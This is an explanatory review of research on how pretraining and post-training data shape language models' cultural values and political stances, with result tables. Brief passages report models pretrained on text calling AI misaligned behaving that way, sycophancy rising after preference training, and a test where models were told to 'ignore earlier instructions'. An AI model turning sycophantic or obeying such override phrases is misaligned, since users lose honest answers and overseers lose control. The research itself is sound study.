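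To test local knowledge, the team wrote 1,700 questions whose correct answers differ between two countries, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" A model passed if it favoured each country's right answer when given that country's label. Both kinds of model received country labels during the test, but only one kind had been pretrained with them.

| Model size | Passed without labels in pretraining | Passed with labels in pretraining |
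|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The labels helped a little, but the team used the same random seed for every training run, so chance may account for part of the gain.

The experiment provides little evidence about values, since knowing which agency publishes a census is factual knowledge. The team judged the models pretrained without one continent's text by how well they predicted news, so nobody knows whether leaving out Africa moved a model's opinions away from those of Africans.

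With 3 billion parameters, the labelled model scored 8.4 percentage points higher than the unlabelled one on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international poll questions. It did no better on another test based on the World Values Survey. In both tests, the labelled model had labels in pretraining and in the questions, while the unlabelled model had neither, so naming the country in the questions may have produced the gain. A model can also learn what Kenyans tend to answer without giving those answers by default.

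In a further test, the team asked models to answer for particular countries and placed the answers on a map of national values. At 1 billion parameters, the labelled model's answers were on average 1.42 units from the requested country, compared with 6.91 for the unlabelled model. The unlabelled model's answers lay far outside the area that real countries occupy, so much of the improvement could come from giving answers that are plausible for any country. The labelled models' answers were still a poor guide to which country the team had asked for.

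### Regional models and their communities

Companies and governments also choose whose text to include when they build models for particular regions. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen on 34 European languages. About 20% of its training text was in English, compared with roughly half for EuroLLM, another European model. To give smaller languages more weight, Tilde repeated some of their text, so each Latvian document appeared more than twice on average.

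Tilde also tried to keep out Russian state propaganda. It first blocked websites on lists of propaganda outlets, but Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. This fits the Chinese case, in which most copies of state-coordinated text were on other sites. The Tilde team therefore used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics, and removed topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

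A topic filter removes documents regardless of which side they take, so it would remove a Russian exile's essay against the war, or a gay Russian's account of daily life, along with the propaganda. The filter applied only to Russian text, so the model could still learn about these subjects from other languages, including Ukrainian and Polish. The team's five benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension, and knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure whether the filtering changed the model's answers about Ukraine. Training an otherwise identical model without the filter would allow that comparison, but it would take another 1.5 million GPU-hours.

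Regional models might still match local people better than general ones do. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in questionnaires about their values and answered questions about concrete situations. The models included leading general ones such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, regional ones from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen fine-tuned on cultural data.

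A substantial gap remained for all three kinds of model, and random samples of a community's participants came closer to the whole community than the models did. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people in the samples also helped define the target. When the models played members of a community, their answers also varied less than people's did, and the models matched adults under 45 better than older adults.

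Telling models to play a member of the culture improved their match on both value questionnaires, but not consistently on the questions about concrete situations. The questionnaire analysis used English answers for the plain prompts and local-language answers for the role-playing prompts, except in Singapore, so some of the improvement may come from the change of language.

There is also no single set of local values for a regional model to match. On one of the questionnaires, demographic groups within a community differed by an average of 0.306 points, not much less than the average difference between communities (0.354). Participants' answers also poorly predicted how they ranked their values in concrete situations, giving the right order for about 53% of pairs of values, compared with 50% for guessing.

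Even if regional models clearly performed better, the difference would be hard to trace to their pretraining text. Yao and colleagues caution that a developer's location is not evidence that a model represents the people there. As their names indicate, the Singaporean model, Qwen-SEA-LION, builds on a Chinese model, and GPT-OSS-Swallow, one of the two Japanese models, builds on an OpenAI model. So other developers chose much of the text that these two models first learned from.

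Developers also post-train their models in different ways. If a Korean model matched Koreans well, the cause could be Korean web pages in pretraining, Korean examples in post-training, or a better understanding of questions in Korean. To separate these causes, researchers would have to pretrain the same model with and without the Korean text, then post-train both versions identically.

### What survives post-training

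Most people use models that have been through post-training, so the choice of pretraining text matters to them only if its effects last through that stage. Tice and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining some models with documents stating that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they behave as people intend, and others with documents stating the opposite. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the models behaved as their documents described on a variety of measures, and that the differences persisted through post-training.

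This is more direct evidence than any survey of finished chatbots, because the researchers changed the documents and checked the behaviour after later training. But documents about how AI systems behave may influence an AI model differently from, say, farmers' essays about land reform, which contain nothing about the model itself. *Alignment midtraining for animals* extends the approach to a more ordinary value, compassion for animals, and raises the concern that later training could "wash out" such values.

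*MAPLE* reports results from before and after post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. The results concern the effect of source labels rather than a change of writers. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models with labels scored than those without.

| Test | Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching answers between countries | 1 billion | 8.2 | 6.5 |
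| Switching answers between countries | 3 billion | 25.1 | 13.6 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 1 billion | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 3 billion | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The larger model lost roughly half of its advantage on both tests. The smaller one kept most of its advantage in switching, and its small advantage on opinions grew. These results probably overstate how well the effect of pretraining lasts. The labelled models also had labels in their fine-tuning examples and test questions, which helped preserve the advantage. The fine-tuning was also light, because the team trained only a set of added parameters and left the pretrained ones unchanged.

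The effect of Chinese scripted news on Llama 2 also survived post-training, but it was weaker when the post-training was in Chinese. So how much survives seems to depend on what the later training contains. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tests this by varying the mix of two groups' opinions after pretraining.

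## Experiments on the opinions in post-training data

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so it is practical for researchers to control the opinions in it. Several teams have trained copies of the same base model, each on examples that express different opinions, and compared the copies' answers.

### Who supplies the examples

Developers get post-training examples from contract annotators, users of existing chatbots and other models. Five public datasets show how developers combine these sources.

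| Dataset | Source of the requests | Source of the answers | Source of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | ChatGPT users | OpenAI models | None |
| Alpaca | An OpenAI model, starting from 175 human-written examples | The same model | None |
| HH-RLHF | Contract annotators | Anthropic models | Contract annotators |
| UltraFeedback | Several existing collections | Various models | A model |
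| PRISM | People in 75 countries | 21 models | The same people |

Models wrote the answers in all five datasets. Human annotators could choose only among these answers, which often express similar values. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by using PRISM's requests to train models towards traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values. All four training methods worked poorly with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and much better with deliberately varied answers from a single model. So recruiting a balanced group of annotators isn't enough if the answers they compare are all alike.

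Evidence about the annotators is patchy. Zhang and colleagues describe the annotators of some earlier datasets as unrepresentative, and they balanced their own annotators by age, gender and ethnicity in five countries. The evidence for commercial chatbots is mostly old. The workers who rated answers for OpenAI in 2022 were mostly young and college-educated, but the company's current contractors may be different.

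Ceron and colleagues found about six left-leaning examples for every right-leaning one in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, compared with fewer than two in its pretraining corpus. However, only 2% to 3% of the post-training examples had any political leaning.

### Stances from ordinary training data

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances throughout post-training. They took four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and fine-tuned one copy of each on WildChat and another on Alpaca. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o judged the stance of five free-form answers to each question, and two of the researchers agreed with its judgements on 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

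The models' stances changed early in training. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, where 72.3% of WildChat's examples related to the 11 topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

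The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its answers and often avoided taking sides. If they are right, the older model influenced the new model's stances more than the users whose requests the dataset contains. Alpaca may give models a habit of agreeing rather than a consistent political outlook, since its examples lean towards support on topics as different as the death penalty and gender equality.

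### Preference data with and without disagreement

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on preference data from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three methods:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate model to score answers, then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.
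- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the comparison with the starting model and mostly stops adjusting once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift", but their published figures for UltraFeedback are more mixed. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
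| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change action | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

SimPO's effects on answers about immigration and climate change are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration the team reports for Alpaca. So "minimal" describes DPO's effect on supportive answers better than SimPO's, although WildChat caused a larger change than any of these.

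The team attributes the mostly small changes to the fact that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If two answers both favour immigration, a model learns nothing about immigration from a preference for the more polite one.

To test this explanation, the team had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 requests. They labeled the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred throughout the other. With the supporting answers preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. With the opposing answers preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which had been rare after fine-tuning. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO had almost no effect in either direction, though its effect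 grew when the researchers weakened its penalty.

Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's stances if the answers clearly disagree. The size of the change depends on the method, but the comparison is not quite fair because the team followed recommended settings, which gave DPO a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 20 times that of the other two methods. This may explain some of DPO's greater effect.

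### From 0% to 100% of the answers

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides the opinions they contain. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, varies only the opinions. It uses poll questions from OpinionQA to compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have a high-school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

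The researchers represented each group by its most common answer and kept only questions on which the two groups' answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They turned half of these questions into training examples by rewording each one 25 times, and set the other half aside for testing.

For each pair of groups, they built 11 corpora in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. The questions were the same in every corpus. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways:

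- supervised fine-tuning alone;
- supervised fine-tuning, then DPO;
- supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO;
- supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO;
- supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates several answers to a question (eight here) and receives rewards for those that match a target. In the main experiment, the earlier stages used a balanced corpus, so any preference came from the final stage.

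The researchers then counted how often a model chose each group's most common answer:

*agreement = matches with group 1 ÷ (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)*

Agreement of 50% means that the model matches both groups equally often. When group 1 supplies more than half of the corpus,

*amplification = agreement − group 1's share of the corpus*

When group 1 supplies less than half, the order of subtraction is reversed. In both cases, a positive result means the model is more one-sided than its corpus.

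Suppose Democrats' answers make up 70% of the corpus and Republicans' answers the other 30%. On 100 test questions, the model picks the Democrats' answer 68 times, the Republicans' answer 12 times and some other answer 20 times. Agreement is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%, and amplification is 85 − 70, or 15 percentage points. Training has halved the Republicans' share, from 30% of the corpus to 15% of the answers that match either party's.

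The table shows the average amplification, in percentage points, across the five ways of training and every unequal mix except 0% and 100%.

| Groups | Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Covered in training | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Party | New | −5.4 | −5.3 | 0.8 |
| Education | Covered in training | 14.2 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Education | New | −16.1 | −17.7 | −11.9 |
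| Religion | Covered in training | 12.3 | 11.6 | 14.1 |
| Religion | New | −4.8 | −4.5 | −4.2 |

On questions covered in training, all three models exaggerated the majority's share for every pair of groups. On new questions, their answers also moved towards the majority, but usually by less than the imbalance in the corpus. If Democrats supply 70% of the training answers and a model agrees with them 62% of the time, its amplification is −8 points, but it still favours Democrats. The effect on new questions levelled off once either group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. It was weakest for education, perhaps because people's opinions on different issues are less closely tied to their schooling than to their party or religion.

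Counting only the model's most likely answer produces some amplification by itself. A model that learned to give the Democrats' answer to every question with a probability of exactly 70% would score 100% agreement, because that answer would always be the most likely. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. They still found amplification, although they caution that the ranking of the training methods may change. In the main analysis, amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO.

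Amplification also fell sharply when the models reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for each answer in the training data, and the models learned to produce an argument before choosing. Agreement then roughly matched the share of answers in the corpus, so when 70% of the answers were Democrats', the models agreed with Democrats around 70% of the time.

The experiment treats each group as if it had a single opinion, although the researchers note that the two parties' full answers were similar on many of the questions. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans answer yes to a question. If Democrats wrote 70% of a corpus, only 52% of its answers would be yes (0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45%). In the experiment, 70% would be yes, because each group gives only its majority answer. An imbalance among real authors would therefore often produce a much smaller imbalance of opinion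 than the ones tested here.

### Why balanced data may not restore balance

A developer who finds a one-sided preference might try to remove it with balanced data. To test whether this works, Liu and colleagues took 11 fine-tuned versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and trained each further on every mix of answers.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning reliably restored balance, since some mix between 40% and 60% brought agreement to 50% whatever the starting preference. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. With some training sequences that included GRPO, no mix restored balance for certain starting models.

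How each method calculates its adjustments explains much of the difference. Suppose a model gives the Democrats' answer with a probability of 0.9 and the Republicans' with 0.1. In supervised fine-tuning, the adjustment from each example is proportional to one minus the probability of that example's answer. This is 0.1 for a Democratic example and 0.9 for a Republican one, so a balanced set moves the model back towards the middle.

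DPO measures progress relative to the starting model, so at the start of training, a pair that prefers the Democrats' answer and a pair that prefers the Republicans' push equally hard in opposite directions and cancel out. GRPO trains the model on differences in reward among its own answers. If all eight answers to a question are the same, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

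Two models can finish training with the same preference, and look the same in an opinion survey, but differ in how easily that preference changes. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training, 39% of Democratic answers switched if the first stage had left the model neutral, but only 14% switched if it had already produced a Democratic preference.

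Preferences can pass from one model to another even through examples that contain no opinions. The team chose pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences and had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on these answers. In every comparison, the smaller models' preferences differed in the same direction as those of the models that wrote their training answers. So a developer who uses a chatbot to write mathematics solutions for a new model might also pass on some of the chatbot's opinions. But the team had given the original models strong preferences, and an ordinary chatbot would presumably pass on less.

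### Training on national survey answers

Developers could also use survey answers to bring a model closer to people in a particular country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tried this with World Values Survey data from 12 countries, training models on 15 questions and testing them on six others. The models received a short description of a real respondent, including nationality, religion and general outlook, and predicted that person's answers. Training raised the accuracy of the largest model, Tulu 3 70B, from 49.7% to 57.9%.

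Always giving each question's most common answer would score 52.6%, so this gain is less impressive than it looks. The model's answers also became less varied. The ratio of their standard deviation to that of people's answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 after training, where 1 means the same spread. It was between 0.70 and 0.87 for the five Western countries, but only 0.11 for Nigeria. Some loss is unavoidable because a short description can't fully determine a person's answers. Ziaei estimates that even the best possible guesser would have a ratio of about 0.31 on average.

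One survey question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The trained model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents, while Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A developer would probably want a chatbot to answer "never" when speaking for itself, but that answer doesn't accurately describe the Kenyans in the survey. Training on survey answers can't satisfy both aims unless the model learns to distinguish speaking for itself from predicting what other people would say.

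Another paper from September 2026, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, shows how training for one country can affect others. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared models with 63 demographic groups in the United States, Slovakia and China on one question, "How important is God in your life?" They then trained two models, each on the answers its five worst-matched groups had given to non-religious questions.

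Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik, a Polish model, on groups that were all American, which reduced the distance between its answers and theirs by 16.8%. But its average distance from Chinese groups rose by 50.2%, and its five worst-matched groups after training were all Chinese. They suggest that the model learned transferable American patterns, but they also discuss a simpler explanation that fits their results, which is that training made the model give higher numbers for every group. This moved its answers closer to those of religious Americans and further from those of secular Chinese respondents. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, on Chinese groups, its distance from those groups rose by 13.9%.

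Czolgowski and Iyasele had trained on each group's most common answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, had more success training a small Llama model on the full spread of Americans' answers to OpinionQA. The average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions left out of training, almost as low as on the training questions (0.12). Improvement on other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topic.

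The evidence that these gains extend beyond surveys is limited. Ziaei tested only survey questions, as did Czolgowski and Iyasele, so their results don't show whether a model's everyday advice would change. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite *CultureLLM*, a 2024 project that trained models on examples based on World Values Survey questions. Those models also became better at detecting offensive language in different cultures, but recognising what people in a country find offensive is different from giving advice that reflects their values. Training can also have side effects. When Jo trained the same Llama model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost some of its ability to write creatively.

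### Which stage sets a model's stances

Ceron and colleagues find that most base models' stances already match those in their training text, while Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning establishes a model's values. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training and left separating its effects from those of pretraining to future work.

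The two teams also measured different things, so they could both be right about the same model. Ceron and colleagues' score depends on whether a model agrees or disagrees with policy statements, while Bhatia and colleagues also count neutral answers.

| Stage | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 12% | 80% | 8% |

Neutral answers rise by 30 percentage points, which Bhatia and colleagues would record as a large shift. But supporting answers outnumber opposing ones by three to two both before and after fine-tuning, so a score based only on support and opposition would not change. In this example, fine-tuning changes how often the model takes a side but not which side it favours, which is determined by pretraining.

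The choice of models and data could explain more of the disagreement. Olmo 3 was the only model in Ceron and colleagues' revised study whose post-training data they could examine. Those data lean the same way as its pretraining corpus, so fine-tuning on them would tend to preserve the base model's leaning. WildChat and Alpaca, by contrast, contain mostly neutral or supportive answers whatever the topic, so fine-tuning on them could easily move a model away from its earlier stances.

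Base models are also hard to question because they have not learned to answer questions. When Liu and colleagues gave their three base models numbered options, the models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so the researchers did not treat these answers as preferences. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite David Rozado's finding that base models look politically neutral compared with chatbots, but a model that answers almost at random would also look neutral.

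Ceron and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about each of 239 statements in 72 ways, including negated and reversed versions, and collecting 30 answers each time. Suppose a base model agrees with a statement 80% of the time and with its opposite 70% of the time. It mostly agrees with either version, but averaging its support for the original position over both gives (80% + 30%) ÷ 2, or 55%, a slight leaning towards that position. Bhatia and colleagues collected five free-form answers to each question. Some of the rapid early change they observed may reflect a model learning to answer questions at all, rather than a change in which side it favours.

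A model can also contain information that its answers don't use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared models' answers with the results of linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The probes distinguished true from false negated statements almost perfectly, even in base models that often answered wrongly. Post-training largely corrected these answers, but on average it worsened the models' judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Stances could work similarly, with pretraining supplying the associations and post-training determining which of them affect the answers. But Laubrock studied questions with correct answers, so the findings may not apply to opinions.

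Ziaei's results suggest that supervised fine-tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers. The Llama 3.1 70B base model's answers were more spread out than people's, with a ratio of 1.22. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, reduced this to 0.59, and two later stages changed it little. The base model's ratios for Western and non-Western countries were nearly equal, but after supervised fine-tuning they were 0.81 and 0.43. These results are compatible with Ceron and colleagues' finding, because a change in spread doesn't have to change which side a model favours.

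Preference optimisation seems to matter more for how much models agree with their users. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the effect of a user's stated position on the answers of OLMo 3.1 32B rose from 19 to 42 percentage points after DPO. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their released versions in 29 model lines. The questions on which a base model gave in to an opposing opinion were almost unrelated to those on which its released version did. Different kinds of behaviour may therefore develop at different stages of training.

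An experiment that varied both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would pretrain two models on corpora that were identical except for their stances on a few issues. They would then fine-tune copies of each model on data that supported those stances, opposed them or never mentioned the issues. After each stage, they would ask every model the same open-ended questions. To make the base models easier to question, the researchers could first train them to answer questions that involve no opinions.

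If fine-tuning on opposing data made the two models' answers alike, that would show fine-tuning can override pretraining. If the models still differed after fine-tuning on data that never mentioned the issues, their stances would have come from their pretraining text. The second comparison is closer to ordinary development, because few post-training examples are political.
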